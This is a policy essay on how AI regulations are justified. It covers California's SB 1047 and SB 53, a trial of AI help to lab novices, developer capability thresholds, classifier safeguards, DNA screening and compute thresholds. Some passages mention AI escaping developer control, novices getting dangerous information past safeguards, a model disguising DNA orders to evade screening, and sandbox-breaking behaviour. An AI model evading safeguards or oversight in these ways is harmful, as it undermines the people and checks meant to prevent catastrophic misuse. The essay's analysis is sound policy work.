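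The first of these limits matters most when someone has to interpret or amend the rule. Suppose both groups support a rule that laboratories must review "high-risk" research before publishing it. A laboratory then wants to publish a method that makes AI systems much better at long-term planning but has no obvious criminal use. People worried about future systems would call it high-risk, and people worried about present harms might not. An official who asks the two groups what the rule is for will get different answers. As Sunstein observes, the people who fill in the details of a general agreement often took no part in making it. A rule that named the types of research it covered would avoid this dispute, but the groups would have to reopen their agreement whenever a new type appeared.

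### California's two AI safety bills

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills about the same danger, SB 1047 and SB 53. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the bills using the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which describes both.

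| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger addressed | Catastrophic harm from the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm from the most powerful models |
| Main duty of large developers | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
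| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Who would update the law's coverage | A new state board | The legislature, advised by a state department |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent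 danger. The law doesn't set a safety standard for them to meet.

The coalitions changed less between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the duties in the bills did. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). CBS News also lists start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress among the opponents. By September 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups. Two technology industry groups opposed it, and three business associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. Some of the industry's largest companies put millions into a last-minute campaign against SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

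Newsom's reasons changed too. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he said the law would help the state monitor and respond to serious incidents, and would offer other governments a model while Congress had no comprehensive policy. The press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), added public trust and innovation. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, mentioned safety only after saying that the law would "democratize access" to computing power.

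### Why one bill failed and the other passed

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the opposition to SB 1047 on its unpersuasive premises. But SB 53 became law even though it addresses nearly the same dangers, which suggests that the premises were not the main problem.

The veto message also counts against their explanation. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's design because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

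These objections don't fully explain the veto either. SB 53 also covers only models above a threshold of computing power, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 1047, it applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi did not believe that Newsom really found the bill insufficiently comprehensive, and suspected a political calculation after heavy lobbying. Earlier that month, Newsom had told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry". That concern fits both decisions better than the objection about small models does.

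The clearest difference between the bills is the burden on companies, which kept shrinking as SB 53 went through the legislature. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was considering a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. By September legislators had removed both provisions to meet opponents' concerns. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. But they still treated the danger as grave, and over the same period they lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

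Fei-Fei Li's views are useful evidence because she took a position on both bills. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed SB 1047, saying it would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024), which also notes that she had her own AI start-up. After the veto, Newsom asked her and two others to lead the study that became the California report on frontier AI. When he signed SB 53, the three said it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Li's stated objection to SB 1047 was its effect on innovation, but she had also helped to write the reasoning behind SB 53, which may have made that bill easier for her to support.

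Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend a more modest version of their claim. People may need much better reasons to accept a ban on releasing a model than to accept a duty to publish a safety plan, as the argument from legitimacy would suggest. Someone who found the premises of SB 1047 weak could then support SB 53 without changing their mind about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor include transparency rules and whistleblower protection among their "no regret" policies. SB 53 also addressed one of the sceptics' objections by excluding harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. On this version of the claim, support depends on both the strength of a bill's premises and the burden it imposes, and two bills aren't enough to separate the two effects.

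The additional reasons for SB 53 probably made less difference. SB 53 appealed to people who cared more about public research than catastrophe, but SB 1047 had included the same plan for a computing cluster and also protected whistleblowers. Industry opposition can't fully explain the different outcomes, since large companies also fought SB 53 and lost. But they got much of what they wanted from the amendments, so they had more influence than the final vote suggests.

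Agreement among experts is not always enough to keep a policy in place. Narayanan and Kapoor have different fears from the AI Futures Project, but they agree with it about independent audits. Their agreement did not save the audit requirement from opponents who had not agreed and would have had to pay for the audits.

SB 53's supporters have not yet had to agree on how to amend it. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. Newsom has also asked the legislature to align the law with any federal standards that are at least as protective. Some supporters may see the law as a first step towards limits on dangerous models, and others as a sensible alternative to limits. They could all vote for a transparency rule in 2025, but they are likely to disagree about whether to add limits if its reports reveal something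 alarming.

### Whether another reason raises support

Unlike case studies, experiments can isolate the effect of a justification. The most relevant experiments concern climate change, where campaigners have long hoped to win over sceptics by offering reasons other than climate change itself.

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Bain and three colleagues reported two studies of people who denied that humans were changing the climate. In a survey of 155 deniers, those who thought climate action would make society more caring, or bring economic and technological progress, were more willing to act in environmentally friendly ways. In an experiment with 347 participants, those who read about either of these benefits expressed stronger intentions to act than those who read about avoiding the risks of climate change. Bain and a larger team later surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Willingness to act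 was correlated about as strongly with belief in these benefits as with belief in the importance of climate change, both among people who were convinced about climate change and among those who were not.

The political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. In two experiments with a combined 1,675 participants, they presented people with either the usual climate-risk justification for cutting emissions or one based on technology and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. The alternatives did not produce more support for climate policy. Bernauer and McGrath concluded that simply reframing the policy was unlikely to help and that advocates might as well keep talking about climate risk.

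The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Bain's experiment measured what people intended to do themselves, while Bernauer and McGrath asked about government policy, which other people would also have to pay for and obey. Bain's team was also looking for reasons that would appeal to deniers, and a message that persuades them may have little effect on the public as a whole. The 24-country survey can't show that believing in the side benefits made anyone more willing to act, since people who already favour a policy tend to believe good things about it.

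Bernauer and McGrath's result is more relevant to AI policy because it concerns support for policies. It gives reason to doubt that lawmakers could win support for an unpopular AI rule by describing it as good for innovation. But most participants had already heard the case for climate policy many times. Opinions about AI regulation may be less settled, which could make a new argument more effective. These experiments also mostly compared one justification with another, so they provide less evidence about a campaign that keeps its original reason and adds a second.

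### Weak reasons beside strong ones

Adding a reason can even backfire. Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar tested this with drug advertisements in six experiments with 3,059 participants, published in 2017. American advertisements for prescription drugs have to list side effects, and often mix serious ones with minor ones. People who saw a mixed list judged the side effects less severe overall than people who saw only the serious ones. They also found the drug more attractive and were willing to pay more for it.

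This makes sense if people average the harms rather than add them up. Suppose someone rates a stroke at 9 for severity and dry mouth at 1. When the advertiser mentions dry mouth as well as stroke, the average falls from 9 to 5, even though the sum rises from 9 to 10.

A campaigner who warns about both mass death from an engineered virus and chatbots' homework mistakes might therefore make AI seem less dangerous than one who warns only about the virus. That is a reason to leave weak arguments out of a speech, but the experiment doesn't show that lawmakers should give only one reason. The participants judged a list of side effects at a glance, while a legislator may read the arguments closely, hear them from different people, or care about only one. A union and a biosecurity group can each make its strongest case to its own members without including the other's arguments.

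The experiments also measured how people reacted to a list, while the earlier arithmetic concerned whether a policy was worth its cost. Mentioning a small additional benefit can make the case for a policy less persuasive, even though the benefit makes the policy itself better. Lawmakers could reasonably count that benefit when deciding whether to act but leave it out of their speeches, provided they put it on the record somewhere.

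### Support after the reason has gone

People may keep supporting a policy after the main reason for it fails. Before the 2004 presidential election, the sociologist Monica Prasad and colleagues interviewed 49 American voters who believed that Saddam Hussein was linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The interviewers showed them evidence against the link, including a statement from President Bush. Only one of the 49 gave up the belief. Others disputed the evidence, turned to other reasons for the Iraq war, or said they had never believed in the link. Some seemed to infer that because the country had gone to war, there must have been a good reason for it, which Prasad and colleagues call *inferred justification*.

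If supporters of an AI rule behave the same way, the rule could keep their support long after a study has refuted its premise. But there is good reason to expect a weaker effect. The researchers chose people who already held the belief and interviewed them during an election, about a war in which Americans were dying. Few voters care as much about a reporting rule for AI companies. The interviews also show how individuals defended a belief, not how long a policy keeps majority support. Americans' overall support for the Iraq war fell a great deal over the following years, although mounting casualties probably contributed as much as the failure to find weapons of mass destruction.

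Several reasons can help a policy keep its majority, depending on whether each supporter relies on one reason or several. Suppose 60% of voters support a rule, all because of the risk of biological weapons. If that reason fails and half of those who relied on it leave, support drops to 30%. Now suppose 20% support the rule because of biological weapons, 20% because of hacking and 20% because they distrust large companies. The same failure reduces support to 50%, which is still short of a majority. If instead every supporter believes all three reasons and would be satisfied with any two, nobody leaves when one fails.

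Researchers can't distinguish these cases by asking people only whether they support AI regulation. They would also have to ask supporters which reasons they accept, and whether they would still support regulation if one of those reasons proved false. Advocates who want a policy to last would do better to persuade existing supporters of a second reason than to recruit a new group that cares about only one.

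### When the warned-of harm doesn't come

A policy can also lose support because its defenders predicted a disaster that didn't happen. The best evidence on failed warnings comes from weather forecasting.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms, even after adjusting for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The likely explanation is that people who had heard many false alarms were slower to take shelter, but the study did not observe what people did.

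False alarms seem to matter less for hurricane warnings than for tornado warnings. In 1996 the hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina and then came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked coastal residents about their decisions and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated. People can follow a hurricane's path for days and see why the forecast was reasonable even though the storm turned away. They have much less information for judging whether a false tornado warning was reasonable.

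Warnings about AI are not very similar to either. A town may get several tornado warnings a year, so its residents can learn how reliable the warnings are, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Residents also decide only whether to take shelter for an hour, while legislators decide whether to keep a law for years, often with lobbyists reminding them of failed predictions. And the public may not distinguish between the people who gave the warnings, so one researcher's reckless forecast could damage the credibility of others.

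How much trust people *should* lose in someone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen depends on how likely that person said it was. Suppose a legislator thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right, one who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% a year and one who puts it at zero. After a quiet year, the legislator's confidence in the first adviser should fall only from 50% to about 49%, and after ten quiet years to about 37%. If the first adviser had put the chance at 80% in the first year, a single quiet year should reduce that confidence to about 17%. A campaigner who presents a 5% risk as a confident prediction may win more votes for a bill, but its supporters will have a harder time defending it after a quiet year.

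## AI rules justified by biological misuse

Supporters of AI rules often warn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can test part of this claim in a laboratory, which nobody can do with claims about superintelligence.

The danger is real only if a model gives a novice help they couldn't otherwise get, and that help removes an important obstacle. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs not only information but also materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which is practical skill learned by doing. One such skill is working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

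Suppose a novice has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a sound plan and a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying it out. A model that guarantees a sound plan raises the overall chance tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but nearly all novices would still fail. A model that also made the hands-on work ten times more likely to succeed would raise the chance to 1 in 100. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model can help with hands-on work.

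### Marginal risk

People could try to make biological weapons before chatbots existed, and a rule about AI can't remove the risk they already posed. It can remove only the marginal risk, which is the risk with the model available minus the risk without it. If *n* people try in a year, each has a chance *s* of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by *r*, then

added attacks per year = *n* × *s* × (*r* − 1).

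With 100 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the risk without AI is 0.1% a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, it adds 0.04 percentage points to that risk, and if it multiplies it by 10, it adds 0.9. A laboratory trial can estimate this multiplier for the steps it covers, but not the number of attempts or the chance of success without AI. AI could also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would never have tried. If attempts doubled and the multiplier was 1.4, the risk would rise to 0.28% a year, mostly because of the extra attempts.

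The result also depends on what counts as "without the model". For a chatbot in 2023, the natural comparison was a search engine. For a new model whose weights anyone can download, it is the internet plus all the downloadable models already released. This comparison is right for deciding on one release, but it can hide a trend. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of success by 10% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though the ten together have raised the chance 2.6-fold.

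### What the laboratory trial can exclude

The 2025 trial described at the start remains the largest public experiment on this mechanism. Hong and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the techniques. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

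Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and superforecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had thought no effect and a doubling equally likely before the trial, learning only that the result was not significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead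 thought no effect and a tripling equally likely, their probability of a tripling should fall to about 22%.

The trial rules out the effect that the forecasters expected. They predicted a 27% success rate with AI, but four successes in 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%.

The secondary results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the other group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the gap was statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. However, the researchers compared the groups on several tasks in two ways, so one significant result could easily be luck. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked across the tasks, but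 this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who are ahead at an early stage tend to stay ahead at later ones.

Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told reporters that the models often gave quick, plausible but wrong answers, Hindustan Times reports. Novices have trouble noticing such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

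The trial could overstate or understate the risk. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a person who passed every task would still be far from having a weapon. But participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, so a determined attacker might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

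Results from tests on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices were much more accurate with AI and beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. On one widely used test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

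These results can all be true, because a high score on the troubleshooting test shows that a model contains the information, but not that a beginner can get it out, recognise a mistake or do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on that test, and the models still made no clear difference to who finished the work.

### What developers concluded about newer models

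AI companies had to decide about safeguards before the trial's results were available. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the models do help, but the two are easy to confuse in a political argument.

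Anthropic now uses two thresholds, defined in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on its tests of the model. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. The participants in the 2025 trial resembled the people in the CB-1 definition, and the trial provides almost no evidence about CB-2.

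The card's summary states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section is more cautious. Anthropic writes there that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having crossed it, and that the new results suggest Mythos 5.1 may have done so. A lawmaker who quoted only the summary would overstate the evidence.

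For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion. Biologists who tried to plan harmful scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No tester has yet given any model a 4, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The model made serious numerical errors and seldom had new ideas, and people without expertise were less likely to catch its mistakes. In a separate exercise, teams using AI had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' plans from those of biologists in other fields. So the model may help trained scientists more than beginners, because scientists know what to ask and which answers to doubt.

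In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, Anthropic also judged that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the judgement about CB-2 "much less clear" than before, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

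In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one biological exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

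Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 evidence, finds that the judgement rests mostly on experts' observations of where the model fell short. Experts can notice weaknesses that an automated test would miss, but assembling a panel is slow and outsiders cannot easily check its verdict.

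Companies can add safeguards before a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic added protections against the development of new weapons to Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies define warning levels below the thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular obstacles. This would make decisions about such models easier to predict, though someone would still have to measure the reduction.

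None of this evidence comes from a randomised comparison, and there seems to be no public laboratory trial of 2026 models. The company's tests cover newer models and more dangerous users than the trial did, but the trial measured what people could do in a laboratory. A government has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Limits on publishing weights

The risk of biological misuse justifies a ban on publishing the weights of capable models only if those models add substantially to what people can already do, including with other models they can download, and nobody else will soon publish one as good. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how quickly public models catch up, the second condition holds only briefly. A rule that covered only the largest general models would also miss small ones trained on biological data. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that such models can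 do some kinds of biological design without enormous computing power.

A ban on publishing model weights is much more valuable if AI proves to be a large help in biological misuse, even if the ban only gives defenders a few months to prepare. If the help proves small, there is almost no biological case for the ban. The ban also keeps the model on the company's own computers, where the company can block dangerous requests and cut off users. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without those protections. Because publication is permanent and a restriction can be temporary, there is a reason to require somewhat less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

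### Safeguards inside models

Companies can also let people use a model but block dangerous requests. Anthropic sells its most capable model as Mythos to organisations it has vetted, and as Fable, with stricter safeguards, to everyone. Programs called classifiers monitor conversations with Fable in real time. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

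The main assumption is that attackers will use a model with safeguards and won't get around them. In the computer-based study of novices, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses despite the safeguards. That is a poor result for the safeguards of the time, although much of that information also has legitimate uses, and the study doesn't cover Fable's stricter classifiers. Safeguards also can't stop an attacker who downloads an equally capable model without them.

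Legitimate researchers bear much of the burden. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the classifiers were stopping too much harmless work. The company continued to block requests in riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust.

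If AI proves to be of little help to attackers, the safeguards mainly inconvenience biologists, and a company can loosen them within weeks. The safeguards might still reveal who is trying to misuse a model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). This suggests that *n* in the formula above is not zero, but it doesn't show that the model's help would have made an attack succeed.

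If the help proves large, safeguards could prevent much of the added risk while leaving most other uses of the model alone. They could also let vetted scientists use the full model to develop vaccines and treatments, which a ban on the model would not allow. But the safeguards' value then depends on whether other developers, at home and abroad, adopt similarly strong ones.

### Screening orders for DNA

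Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening because it helps whether or not the danger comes from AI. Their recommendation assumes that an attacker needs to order DNA, that every seller carries out the checks, and that the checks detect dangerous orders, but it assumes nothing about how much a chatbot helps a novice.

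If that help proves small, screening still protects against trained biologists and novices who learn from books. If it proves large, more attackers will get far enough to place an order, so screening will stop more of them.

AI could also weaken screening by helping attackers disguise their orders. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for this ability, and the model met all the test's criteria for one of ten targets. The company's lowest level of concern required all ten. Anthropic concluded that its models can get past some kinds of check but not reliably, and it doubts that the test predicts real success. Screening companies will still have to keep improving their checks as models improve.

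The table shows the expected net benefit of each of the three measures by itself, in millions of dollars a year, calculated from invented figures. The yearly risk of an attack without AI is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, and an attack would cost $500 billion. The limit on publishing weights costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of the risk that AI adds. Safeguards cost $300 million and prevent 60% of the added risk. Screening costs $100 million and prevents 30% of the whole risk, including the part unrelated to AI.

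| Measure | AI gives no help | AI multiplies success by 1.4 | AI multiplies success by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on publishing weights | −1,000 | −900 | 1,250 |
| Safeguards inside models | −300 | −180 | 2,400 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 50 | 110 | 1,400 |

Screening is the only one of the three that is worth its cost in every column, but safeguards do more good when AI helps attackers a lot. If AI also let half of the attackers that screening would have caught evade it by disguising their orders, screening's benefit in the last column would fall from 1,400 to 650.

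The figures also imply that safeguards become worthwhile once AI doubles an attack's chance of success, and the limit on weights once AI multiplies that chance by five. From their pooled data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If that ratio applied to a whole attack, the limit on weights would not be worthwhile for the models of mid-2025, because the whole interval is below five, but safeguards might be, because the interval extends above two. Different costs could change these conclusions, and the trial covered only some of the steps in an attack.

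A government can combine measures. RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon, and recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening, and detection of misuse. These layers partly overlap, so their benefits in the table can't simply be added together. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, will work on preventing misuse and on new medicines and vaccines. The medicines and vaccines would be useful even if terrorists never used AI.

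### Old trials and new models

Rigorous evidence tends to come out after more powerful models do, as Anthropic found with a laboratory trial it supported. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The trial ended in August 2025. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by November, and the trial's results came out in February 2026.

If supporters of a rule told the public that chatbots could already turn beginners into weapon-makers, opponents can now cite a randomised trial against them. To argue that newer models are different, supporters have to rely on tests that the models' developers designed and interpreted. This weakens the public case for the rule, even if the danger from the newest models has grown.

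The more closely a lawmaker thinks old and new models are linked, the more the trial should change their view of current models. Suppose the lawmaker gave a 50% chance that 2025 models tripled a novice's odds of success, and thinks current models have a 95% chance of giving that much help if the 2025 models did and a 40% chance if they didn't. Before the trial, the probability for current models is about 68%. If the trial lowers the probability for the 2025 models to 22%, as in the earlier calculation, the probability for current models falls to about 52%. The trial should therefore make the lawmaker less worried about current models, but it should reassure them much less about those than about the 2025 models.

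The trial's finding that models can do very well on written tests without clearly helping beginners in a laboratory still matters, because developers use some of those tests to judge new models. A higher score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the gap between test performance and practical help has closed. The gap might close if models make fewer errors or get better at guiding people through practical work, but only another experiment with beginners would show whether it has.

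Such an experiment would need to be much larger. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They could use fewer people by measuring progress through the steps instead of completion, as Hong and colleagues also did, but progress is a less direct measure of danger. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy has to adapt as new evidence comes in. An if-then rule would suit that approach if someone paid for regular trials.

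When a trial doesn't support the rule, its supporters can reply that models have improved since. That is reasonable now, because models have improved a great deal. But supporters could say the same after every later trial, so anyone who gives this reply should say in advance what result, from which models, would persuade them to drop the rule.

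## AI rules justified by forecasts of capability

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so rules for future models depend on forecasts of what those models will be able to do. Lawmakers have used such forecasts to defend special duties for models trained with large amounts of computation, government access to models before their release, and a ban on superintelligence.

### Thresholds of computation

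Developers can count the additions and multiplications used to train a model. A *compute threshold* is a number of these operations above which legal duties apply to the model. The European Union's AI Act adds a level of scrutiny above 10²⁵ operations, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. SB 53, California's transparency law, covers models above 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶, but set a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

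These laws are meant for a scenario in which a developer trains a general model that could help with a catastrophic attack, or escape human control, before anyone knows it is dangerous. They depend on the assumption that models trained with more computation tend to be more dangerous. Models have generally become more capable as developers used more computation, and a more capable model can do more harm. A developer can also estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities.

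The relationship between training compute and risk was never exact. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the advantages of using thresholds but accepts that some models above a threshold may pose little risk and some below it may pose a great deal. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that a small model can do harm if someone uses it in a sensitive setting. Biden's much lower threshold for biological models implied that the same amount of compute is more dangerous in some fields than in others.

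### When a proxy stops working

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), Winter and Bullock examine rules that use something easy to measure as a proxy for what the drafters care about. An imperfect proxy can still be worthwhile because it is easier to apply. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. A rule becomes *misspecified* when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. It is underinclusive if it misses cases the drafters would have wanted to cover, and overinclusive if it covers cases they would have left alone.

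A rule can fail in this way while the danger behind it is as serious as ever. In the earlier formula for a policy's net value, *e* falls because the rule now applies to the wrong models, but *p* and *H* stay the same. The fall in *e* is a reason to rewrite the rule.

The closest precedent is the American limit on supercomputer exports in the 1990s. The government wanted to stop other countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed and had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers made abroad got faster.

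| Year | Threshold (millions of operations per second) |
| --- | --- |
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The threshold rose more than 400-fold in nine years, roughly doubling every year, but raising it didn't keep the rule effective. In the late 1990s people learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around any threshold. The government didn't replace the measure until 2006, by which time, according to Winter and Bullock, the controls had been badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

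Drafters can also build a mistaken forecast into a definition. In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a common household appliance, and required royalties to the music industry on digital recording equipment. The law's definition of a digital music recording left out recordings stored on computer hard drives, but people ended up copying music with computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the law didn't apply, because the player copied its music from a computer.

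### Cheaper training and longer runs

AI developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability as their methods improve, and the computation itself also gets cheaper. Winter and Bullock cite a fall in the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy, from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only a tenth as many in a little over three years. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying well below California's threshold. If the price of computation also halved every two years, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would by then cost about a third of what it does now, so the law would also cover more developers whose models were well behind the best.

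Training is also only part of the computation that matters, because a user can often get better results from a model by letting it work for longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026. A typical run by the better model used 73.1 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the whole run would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations for a hypothetical model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time. That is less than a millionth of California's threshold. AISI thinks a bigger budget could have improved the results. The same model can therefore be more dangerous when someone spends more on running it, and neither law's threshold counts that spending.

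Officials can respond more easily under the European law than under California's. The European Commission can change the threshold, or add other measures of a model's ability, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose one. In California the legislature would have to amend the law, although the state's technology department will recommend changes each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using computation as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and the European law comes closer to that approach.

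Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the thresholds on the grounds that governments can raise them whenever a new generation of models turns out to be harmless. Raising the thresholds corrects overinclusion, but correcting underinclusion would require lowering them, and the rules would then cover many more models, most of them probably harmless.

Winter and Bullock also recommend regular reviews and a clause in the law that states its purpose, so that judges know what the number is for. They admit there is little evidence on how well such clauses work. The clause would also give opponents a written claim to attack, though American courts seldom strike down a statute on that ground.

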